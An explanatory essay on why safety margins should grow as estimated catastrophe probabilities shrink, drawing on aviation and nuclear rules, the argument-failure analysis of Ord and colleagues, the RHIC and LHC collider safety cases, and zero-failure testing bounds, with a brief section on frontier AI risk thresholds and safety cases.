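# Why safety margins should grow as estimated catastrophe probabilities shrink

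## What it means to put a safety margin on a probability

Regulators and engineers often decide whether a dangerous technology may operate by comparing an analyst's estimate of the probability of catastrophe with the highest probability they will accept. A safety margin on a probability is the gap they require between the two in case the estimate is wrong. An estimate of one in ten may well be off by a factor of two or three, but an estimate of one in a billion can be off by a factor of a thousand or more. The idea that margins should widen as estimates get smaller comes from this difference.

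Aviation and nuclear power have long used numbers of this kind, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Both rules specify a harm and a period of exposure as well as a number. The number means little without these, since an hour of flight and a year of reactor operation are very different exposures.

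### Estimate, limit and margin

The *estimate* is the probability of catastrophe that an analysis gives. The *limit* is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. The *safety margin* is the factor by which the estimate must be below the limit before the decision-maker accepts the risk. Suppose the limit is one in a million per year and the margin is ten. The decision-maker would reject a risk estimated at one in two million per year, even though it is below the limit, but accept one estimated at one in ten million.

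*Relative error* is the true probability divided by the estimate. If an analysis reports one in ten million and the truth is one in a million, the relative error is ten. Margin and relative error fit together in a simple way. Write L for the limit, m for the margin, e for the estimate and p for the true probability. The decision-maker accepts the risk when e is no larger than L/m. If p/e is also no larger than m, then p cannot exceed L. A margin of ten therefore covers any analysis that understates the danger up to tenfold. It does not cover a hundredfold understatement, unless the estimate happened to pass with room to spare. (A relative error below one means that the analyst overstated the danger, which may waste money but does not breach the limit.)

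"Margin" also has a physical sense in engineering, where it is the distance between the load a component may have to bear and its capacity to bear it. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, a paper on the safety of engineered facilities, treats both load and capacity as uncertain, so the question becomes how likely the load is to exceed the capacity. Similarly, in tests of what an AI model can do, the margin is the distance between the model's measured ability and the level of ability that would be dangerous.

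### Relative and absolute error

People who work with small probabilities compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so one in a million and one in a billion are three orders apart. To see why this scale matters, suppose an analyst has overlooked one route to catastrophe that adds one in a million to the true probability. The absolute error, the difference between the true probability and the estimate, is then one in a million in every row below.

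| Estimate | True probability | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.100001 | 1.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001001 | 1.001 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million | 1,001 |

An error of one in a million that raises a risk estimate from 10% to 10.0001% wouldn't change anyone's decision, but an error of the same size makes a one-in-a-billion estimate wrong by a factor of about a thousand. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) draws this contrast with slightly different numbers. An error that moves a probability from 10% to 10.001% matters little, while an error of the same size doubles an estimate of 0.001%. The paper focuses on one source of error, the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed.

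The table assumes that the overlooked addition stays at one in a million whatever the estimate, but real errors need not behave like that. If an analyst misreads every failure rate by 20%, a calculation that simply adds those rates will also be off by 20%, whether the rates are large or small. The relative error then stays the same, and there is no reason for the margin to grow. How far margins should widen depends on which kind of error dominates when people estimate very small probabilities, which is largely an empirical question.

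### Chance in the world and doubt about the chance

An estimate of a probability involves two sorts of uncertainty, and a safety margin deals with only one of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* uses the example of a relief valve, which opens to release excess pressure. Even an engineer who knew the valve's failure rate perfectly could not say how many times it will work before it fails, because that depends on chance. Risk analysts call this *aleatory* uncertainty. In practice the engineer does not know the failure rate perfectly either. This gap in knowledge is *epistemic* uncertainty, and more testing can narrow it. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a literature review, defines the two similarly: aleatory uncertainty persists even under complete information, while epistemic uncertainty comes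 from incomplete knowledge of parameters, models or mechanisms.

Nuclear analysts express the second kind as a "probability of frequency", a spread of more and less credible values for a rate. In one example from the Commission, the analyst's middle value for a rate is 4.6 in 100,000, and the analyst is 95% sure that the true rate is below 7.8 in 100,000, which is less than twice the middle value. The range can be much wider for rarer events, as the Commission's industry-wide figures for pumps show. Normally running pumps failed 225 times in about 59.6 million hours, or once in roughly 265,000 hours. Service water pumps failed only twice in about 16.3 million hours, or once in roughly eight million. The top of a standard 95% confidence interval is about 1.3 times the bottom for the first rate and about thirty times the bottom for the second. The service water pumps ran for fewer hours, but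 that explains only part of the difference, because pumps failing at their rate would have produced only about seven failures in 59.6 million hours, which is still very few for estimating a rate. More reliable equipment has fewer failures over the same number of hours, so the range of credible values for its failure rate spans a larger factor.

Kutej and Rass list design margins and redundancy among the ways to manage chance variation. A margin on a probability instead allows for the possibility that someone has misjudged a component, such as a valve or pump, and leaves the component itself unchanged.

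For a single event, the two kinds of uncertainty merge into one number. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates this with a coin that may or may not be fair, where someone who cares only about the next toss has one uncertainty, whether it will land heads. That number is the average of the possible chances, weighted by their credibility. If a coin is equally likely to have a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, the average is 50%, the same as for a coin known to be fair. But if a catastrophe's probability is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a million, the average is about one in two million, which is some 500 times the lower value and only half the higher one. When the possible values are orders of magnitude apart, the high ones dominate the average, so doubt about a tiny probability tends to raise it.

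The line between chance and ignorance is less firm than these examples suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, draw it pragmatically: uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatory for one question and epistemic for another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a crack spreading through a weld, which depends on the local condition of the metal. An engineer can treat that condition as chance when asking about a weld picked at random, but for one particular weld an inspector could in principle find it out. Some analysts go further and regard all uncertainty as epistemic, with models of chance as a convenient way to organise it.

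Kutej and Rass also distinguish *ignorance*, where an analyst does not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and so cannot give even a plausible range. Ignorance makes choosing a margin difficult, because picking a factor of ten or a thousand means judging how wrong the estimate could be.

### Three practices in AI safety

Epistemic uncertainty is especially large for advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the lack of historical data and to the way developers make these systems. Developers train a model on data rather than assembling it from designed parts, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour. Three practices that developers and regulators use to manage the risk raise the problem of safety margins.

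A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills more than a given number of people. AI companies have mostly preferred *capability thresholds*, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

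*Capability evaluations* test what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability is a source of risk, not the risk itself, so a test score is one input to an estimate of harm.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers or regulators can use it to decide, for example, whether to release a model.

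The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, already requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that improves after the assessment. It also has to cover weaknesses in the assessment, including tests that fail to bring out all that a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no figure, and there is little settled practice for choosing one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts do not yet agree on what counts as the state of the art in modelling these risks.

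### Three claims that sound alike

The statement that margins should grow as probabilities shrink can mean three different things, and people often slide from one to another.

Saying that safety margins should grow can mean that the *required* ratio between limit and estimate should grow. A decision-maker with a limit of one in ten might accept an estimate half that size, while one with a limit of one in a million might require an estimate a hundred times smaller than the limit. On this reading, a ratio that gives enough protection for large probabilities gives too little for small ones. This is a separate point from the fact that, under a fixed limit, the actual ratio rises automatically as the estimate falls. An analyst can always meet the requirement on paper by producing a smaller estimate.

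Putting a safety margin on a probability can mean setting a floor below which a smaller estimate earns no further credit. The floor is the lowest probability that the evidence can support, whatever the calculation yields. If the analyst in the earlier example cannot rule out the overlooked route that adds one in a million, the true probability may be about one in a million whether the report says one in a hundred million or one in a trillion. Under a limit of one in 100,000, this does no harm, because both reports pass. Under a limit of one in ten million, neither should pass. Evidence that rules out the overlooked route would help, but further calculation of the same kind would not.

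Multiplying the estimate by its possible relative error gives the highest true probability the decision-maker has to plan for. As long as the error grows more slowly than the estimate shrinks, this product keeps falling, and a smaller estimate provides some safety, though less than it appears to. Once the error grows as fast as the estimate shrinks, the product stops falling, so the growing ratio produces the floor.

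Or it can mean that *protection should rest on something other than the estimate*. A physical barrier or a fixed design rule applies whatever probability the analyst has calculated. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of the wider range of risks. A deterministic guarantee is a requirement that the system must always meet in specified conditions. They want the same combination for AI, but note that strong guarantees are hard to give because current models are opaque.

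Evidence for one of these three claims does not settle the others. A record of badly wrong estimates would be a reason to demand a wider ratio, but it would not show where the floor lies. Nor would it show that a barrier deserves more trust than a calculation, since barriers also fail.

The claim concerns relative margins. The absolute allowance for error, meaning the limit minus the largest estimate that passes, may stay the same or shrink. With a limit of 20% and a margin of two, the largest passing estimate is 10%, which leaves ten percentage points for error. With a limit of one in a million and a margin of a thousand, the largest passing estimate is one in a billion, which leaves just under one in a million. The second margin is 500 times larger than the first, but its absolute allowance is about 100,000 times smaller. Whether so small an allowance matters depends on the stakes, as Ord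 and colleagues acknowledge. In their comparison, an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not justify the additional analysis, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths does, because it amounts to a thousand deaths on average.

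## The chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong

An expert who estimates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe relies on an argument that may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that the estimate is therefore the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. A decision-maker needs the overall probability, which includes the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong and can be much higher.

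Write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound. The expert's report gives P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The rules of probability connect it to P(X), the probability that matters:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The symbol ¬A means "not A" and stands here for *argument failure*, a serious flaw in the argument's theory, model or calculation. The second term in the sum, called the error term, is the chance of such a flaw multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

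In the paper's example, the reported risk is one in a billion, and the argument behind it looks so solid that a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also gives catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance if the argument is flawed. The first term of the sum is then just under one in a billion, and the error term is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Even a proof that catastrophe is impossible leaves some risk, because setting P(X|A) to zero does not change the error term.

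Adding an error term of one in a million to estimates of different sizes has the same effect as the overlooked route to catastrophe discussed earlier. The next table also shows how much of each total comes from argument failure. It leaves out the factor P(A), which is close to one.

| Reported estimate | Estimate plus error term | Ratio to the estimate | Share due to argument failure |
|---|---|---|---|
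| 1 in 100 | 0.010001 | 1.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million | about 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.000001 in a million | about 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

Lowering the reported figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion reduces the total probability of catastrophe by only a tenth of a percent, whereas halving the chance of a flaw in the argument would almost halve it. However low the reported figure is, the total cannot fall below the part that comes from possible flaws.

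The error term can change as the estimate shrinks. If an analyst gets the smaller number from a longer calculation, the error term may grow because there are more places to go wrong. It shrinks if the extra work makes the argument more reliable, for instance because a second team has checked it.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point about an election forecast in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose a model puts the incumbent's chance of losing at one in a billion. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less confident than that in the incumbent's victory, because programmers introduce bugs and staff publish results with the candidates swapped far more often than once in a billion times. Alexander distinguishes the internal level of confidence, which is the model's figure, from the external level, which is the figure a person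 should act on.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts commonly divide doubts about an argument into doubts about the model and doubts about the values of its parameters. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out arithmetical slips and failures of the underlying theory. They divide the argument into theory, model and calculation instead. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the relevant bodies, and then calculates. The argument is sound only if all three hold up:

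P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

A theory or model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features precisely enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is adequate in many situations, but not for the orbits of electrons.

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat flows through it. He did not include the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. A physicist who left it out today would be making a modelling mistake, but in Kelvin's time physics itself was incomplete. Because the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, the formula makes the model's adequacy conditional on the theory.

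Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954, shows that a model can fail even when the theory behind it is sound. The designers at Los Alamos were specialists in a hard science and knew how high the stakes were, but they predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen. They understood the relevant physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew.

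Calculations also fail because of more mundane mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A standard search routine in the Java programming language had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

Ord and colleagues estimate P(¬A) roughly, using error rates from other fields. Hospital studies find errors in about 5% of drug administrations (the median across studies), and 15–40% of these are errors of dose, so staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. People who estimate catastrophic risks probably calculate more reliably than busy hospital staff, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. For whole papers, they use retraction rates. Journals in a large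 biomedical database retracted about six papers in 100,000, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

These figures are only a rough guide, because none comes from risk assessments. Retraction counts leave out flaws that nobody noticed and include some cases of misconduct. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that any single argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a serious flaw.

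### The strangelet bound

Particle colliders are the paper's main test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

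Physicists replied with the cosmic ray argument. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that have been colliding with other matter at enormous speeds for billions of years. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) cite the surface of the Moon and the interstellar gas from which new stars form as places where such collisions have evidently done no harm.

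Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a possible gap in the simplest form of this argument. When a cosmic ray strikes a nucleus at rest, any strangelet produced would move at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in its next collision. A collider's beams meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost stationary, which is more dangerous. They therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space. They estimated how often lead nuclei collide this way, how many strangelets would have built up in interstellar gas over ten billion years, and how many of those would have ended up in new stars. A strangelet would consume its star and release energy on the scale of a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the probability of producing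 a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. For the 20 billion collisions a year planned at RHIC, this gave a risk of at most two in a billion per year.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which they say would easily overshadow the risk figure. The comparison also depends on how likely catastrophe is if there is an error. With a 0.3% chance of error, the possibility of error adds more than two in a billion to the risk only if that probability is above about one in 1.5 million. Most people would probably put it higher for a process that nobody fully understands, but this is a judgement.

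The physicists conceded that someone could always find a special hypothesis under which the danger remained. For example, strangelets might be stable only up to about the mass of the Earth, so that stars could contain them without anyone noticing. Dar and colleagues put the probability of this at about 10⁻⁴⁹, because the constants of the theory would have to match to roughly that precision. This figure also depends on an argument about how likely such coincidences are, and no one can be sure of that argument to anything like one part in 10⁴⁹.

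If the argument is sound, two in a billion a year is still only an upper bound on the risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that the evidence is consistent with a true risk of zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would accept a risk that large. Over RHIC's planned ten years, it allowed a risk of two in 100 million, or an expected 120 deaths in a population of six billion. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they tightened their calculations and withdrew the reassurance, though they still considered the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets sufficient by itself. Kent's own paper overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, which he corrected in 2015 after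 a reader queried it.

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raised a deeper problem. It argued that the Earth's long survival is poor evidence of safety, because even if cosmic collisions destroyed most planets, anyone able to look into the matter would be living on one that had survived. Evidence from other planets and stars mostly avoids this selection effect, since Neptune or a distant star could have been destroyed without killing anyone on Earth. The exception is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

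Ord and colleagues present this as a demonstrated flaw in a safety case under which a real machine had been operating. The criticism is fair for vacuum decay and for any argument based on the Earth's survival, but it is much weaker against the supernova argument, which uses distant stars.

Tegmark and Bostrom also proposed a way to fix the argument. If catastrophes often sterilised regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They therefore inferred that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's figure that the dangerous collisions occur at least a thousand times more often in nature than in accelerators, they put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

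Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a basic error in the repair. If catastrophes destroy planets only after they form, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of surviving any given length of time, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. Kent added that the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions supported a factor of ten, not a thousand. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for finding loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent's objection is weaker there because vacuum decay would also prevent planets from forming later in the region it destroyed.

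### How a second argument helps

A different fear was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the official reassurance changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. CERN replied in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but experiments had not confirmed. In 2004 a prominent physicist questioned that theory, and CERN commissioned more work.

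The result was a much stronger case by Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. It has three parts, each of which assumes that the previous one has failed:

- Microscopic black holes should decay almost instantly. Several separate derivations support this, as does the general principle that in quantum mechanics any decay that can happen will happen.
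- If they did not decay, they should keep the electric charge that most of them would have at birth. Cosmic rays would have been making the same charged black holes for billions of years, and bodies such as the Sun would have stopped and trapped them, evidently without harm.
- If they were both stable and neutral, the outcome would depend on the distance at which gravity begins to feel the effect of extra dimensions. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within the Sun's lifetime. Above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

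The two ranges in the last part overlap by more than a factor of ten, which gives a physical margin.

A second argument helps because catastrophe now requires both to fail. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure and the two are independent, both fail only one time in a million. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after a double failure, the error term falls from one in a million to one in a billion. Most of this reduction depends on the arguments being independent. If the second argument fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, perhaps because both use the same physics, the error term falls only to one in ten million. Kent had warned about this problem at RHIC, where the evidence from space depended on some of the theory it was supposed to support.

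The first two parts of the LHC case share physics. Black holes would lose their charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles, and Giddings and Mangano say that this follows from quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation. Unusually, this connection makes the case stronger, because the dangerous black hole is one that loses its charge but does not decay, and if the shared principles were wrong, it would probably do neither. However, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, point out that Hawking radiation depends on what happens across the black hole's horizon and the Schwinger mechanism does not. If something unknown at the horizon prevented decay, black holes could still lose their charge, and safety would then depend on the evidence from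 white dwarfs.

### If the argument fails

Ord and colleagues praise this layered case but do not think that it settles the matter. They ask how small the error term would have to be for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. The total probability of disaster cannot be lower than the error term, and a disaster would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society will accept *l* expected deaths, it follows that

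P(X|¬A) P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*

If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, the error term can be at most about 1.5 in ten million. They grant that the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case may be as low as one in 10,000. Even then, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they think it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

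The result is sensitive to the one-in-10,000 figure. If each of the three parts had an independent one-in-100 chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million, and the probability of disaster given failure could be as high as 15%. The paper acknowledges that supporting arguments and independent checks could considerably reduce the chance of a flaw.

The overall probability of catastrophe depends much more on P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The next table again uses a reported estimate of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and varies only P(X|¬A).

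| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Overall probability | Ratio to the report's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The highest estimate of P(¬A) from retraction figures is ten times the lowest. No comparable records exist for P(X|¬A), and Ord and colleagues accept that hardly anyone would claim to know its value. Their thousandfold correction follows from a number they assumed as an example.

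A reader commenting on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, objected that a flaw in the reasoning would mean only that nobody had proved the LHC safe. The formula allows for this, since P(X|¬A) can be far below one, but it provides no way to choose the value. Ignorance does not justify choosing 50%. *The Daily Show on probability theory* (2009), a physicist's blog post, discusses a man who gave the LHC even odds of destroying the world because it either would or would not. He ignored everything people know about high-energy collisions.

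As a more useful starting point, Alexander suggests that if an argument turns out to be worthless, people should return to what they would have believed without it. Someone who is 99% sure that an argument is sound can therefore use it to reduce their earlier probability by a factor of at most 100, however small a probability the argument gives. But people also disagree about the earlier probability. One commenter on Alexander's post argued that the theory which predicts microscopic black holes also predicts that they evaporate. If that theory is wrong, the most likely outcome is that colliders make no black holes at all, so P(X|¬A) should be tiny. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a flaw makes disaster likely, but it does not cover flaws that affect only the evaporation, which the later parts of the LHC case address.

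The answer also depends on what counts as a flaw. Sokolov and Pshirkov found that the 2008 analysis had estimated how many black holes the Earth would trap by assuming they all had the lowest possible mass. For the larger collider they were studying, this simplification would have given only 50–70% of the correct number. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion, because the main argument is that trapped black holes would do no harm. If A fails whenever a paper contains a mistake of this kind, P(¬A) is high but P(X|¬A) is very low. If A fails only when a mistake overturns the conclusion, P(¬A) is lower and P(X|¬A) is higher. Either definition works if the analyst uses it for both probabilities, but taking P(¬A) from general error rates and P(X|¬A) from the worst kind of flaw exaggerates the risk.

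Johnson comes close to doing this when he applies the point to courts. He considers what a judge should do if someone sues to stop a dangerous experiment and the scientists reply with a minuscule probability. Someone who helped write the LHC analysis had spoken of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson argues that the chance of error makes such a number almost meaningless, and uses a borrowed error rate of one in ten or one in 100 as the ceiling on the risk. He adds that a wrong safety assessment would not make the LHC dangerous, but his ceiling does not reflect this, since it equals the total risk only if every flaw leads to disaster. The one-in-ten figure is also shaky, because Johnson applies it to articles in two leading journals, while Ord and colleagues give it as the share of individual statistical results with errors, mostly of rounding and transcription.

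His practical advice does not depend on these rates. He wants judges to examine how the scientists reached their assessment: whether their careers are at stake, how long the chain of reasoning is, and how many of its assumptions were discretionary. A judge can do this without a physics degree, and the answers provide evidence about P(¬A), though little about P(X|¬A).

### Three objections

When an estimate is of moderate size, allowing for a flawed argument can lower it as easily as raise it. Suppose the estimate is one in 100, and both the chance that the argument is wrong and P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong, are one in a thousand. The full formula then gives 0.009991, slightly below the original estimate. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be much higher and only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues argue that practically any value of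 P(X|¬A) will exceed such an estimate and so raise the total.

The reply does not apply to every small probability. Alexander considers a lottery with a billion players, in which Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery may be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it fixed in Bob's favour than in anyone else's, so doubts about the model do not change his chance. It is small because one player is certain to win and all billion are equally likely to be that player. The probability in a safety estimate, by contrast, is small because of the evidence for safety, and it should rise if that evidence turns out to be faulty.

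Others have objected that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, and even a minute probability seems too high when the whole future is at stake. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. Kent had faced a similar objection to his strict limits for colliders. He thought it premature to worry that such limits would halt all progress until someone could name specific activities they would wrongly stop. For RHIC, he believed that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could have lowered the bound substantially.

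The pencil reply is convincing for pencils, but it requires a judgement about which mechanisms are plausible enough to upset the balance. A commenter on Alexander's post applied the same reasoning to cryptography, since all the mathematicians who call it harmless could conceivably be mistaken. Anyone who finds this worry absurd for cryptography but not for colliders must believe that P(X|¬A) is extremely small only for cryptography. That may well be true, but it can't be derived from the formula.

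The last objection is that Ord and colleagues' own argument may also be wrong. They agree, but calculate that the estimate should rise even if they are probably wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that readers should accept their revised estimate of one in a million. The weighted average is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

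The arithmetic is correct, but it gives weight to bad arguments for high estimates too. If someone claims that the risk is one in ten, and a listener gives the claim a 1% chance of being right, the listener's overall estimate rises to about one in a thousand. A high figure dominates this kind of average even when it has little support, so the evidence for it needs as much scrutiny as the evidence for the low figure. For the one-in-a-million estimate, that means asking why P(X|¬A) should be set at one in a thousand.

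## What testing without failures can and cannot show

An engineer can run a system many times and count the failures, which seems to avoid long theoretical arguments about every way it could fail. For a very safe system the count is usually zero, and the engineer then has to decide how small a failure probability that result supports.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect another. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

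(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if a system passes n tests without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such tests, that bound is one failure in 1,000 uses. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound stays at zero when no failures turn up, so the true probability could be anywhere between zero and the upper bound.

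Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a real use of this reasoning. A nuclear utility offered to test the software that shuts down one of its reactors in an emergency. The target was a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system fails when needed, of no more than one in 1,000. The software would have to handle 5,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a mistake. For 99% confidence, the standard calculation requires 4,603 tests without failure, and a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely requires 4,602. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system that used no software.

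If the software fails during the test, the engineers fix the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright showed that repeating the original test can be too lenient, since even unrepaired software will eventually pass if tested enough times. Under their rule, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the target from 4,602 failure-free demands to 5,635. The new target is lower than the original only if the failure comes after the 2,033rd demand.

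The next table shows how the amount of testing grows with the claim.

| Claimed upper bound on failure probability | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

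If a system completes n tests without a failure, the lowest failure probability that testing alone can support is 3/n. Supporting a probability ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many tests, again without a failure. After 3,000 such tests, the limit is one in a thousand, so an analyst who reports one in a billion is claiming a probability a million times lower than the tests support.

### Starting from ignorance

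Flight controls and similar systems run continuously, so engineers count hours instead of demands. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone who knows nothing else about a system should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate λ, which makes the chance of surviving a further time t equal to e^(−λt). If the observer starts by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, then after the clean run the weight on each value is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

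P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving another million. To infer a median time to failure of a billion hours, the observer needs to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. But they argue that a much stronger conclusion has to come from what the observer believed before the test, because the test adds so little. In their example, the system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000. One observer gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test and a 50% chance after it runs without failure, which is just enough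 to meet the requirement.

After a clean test, the observer's probability of a very long life equals their earlier probability of it divided by their earlier probability that the system would pass. This observer had given the system about a 92% chance of passing, so the pass changed little. An observer who gave it a 50% chance of passing and a 25% chance of lasting a million hours would also end up at 50%, and would have learned more from the test. But that observer must already have believed that a system able to run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for a million, and the test provides no evidence for that belief.

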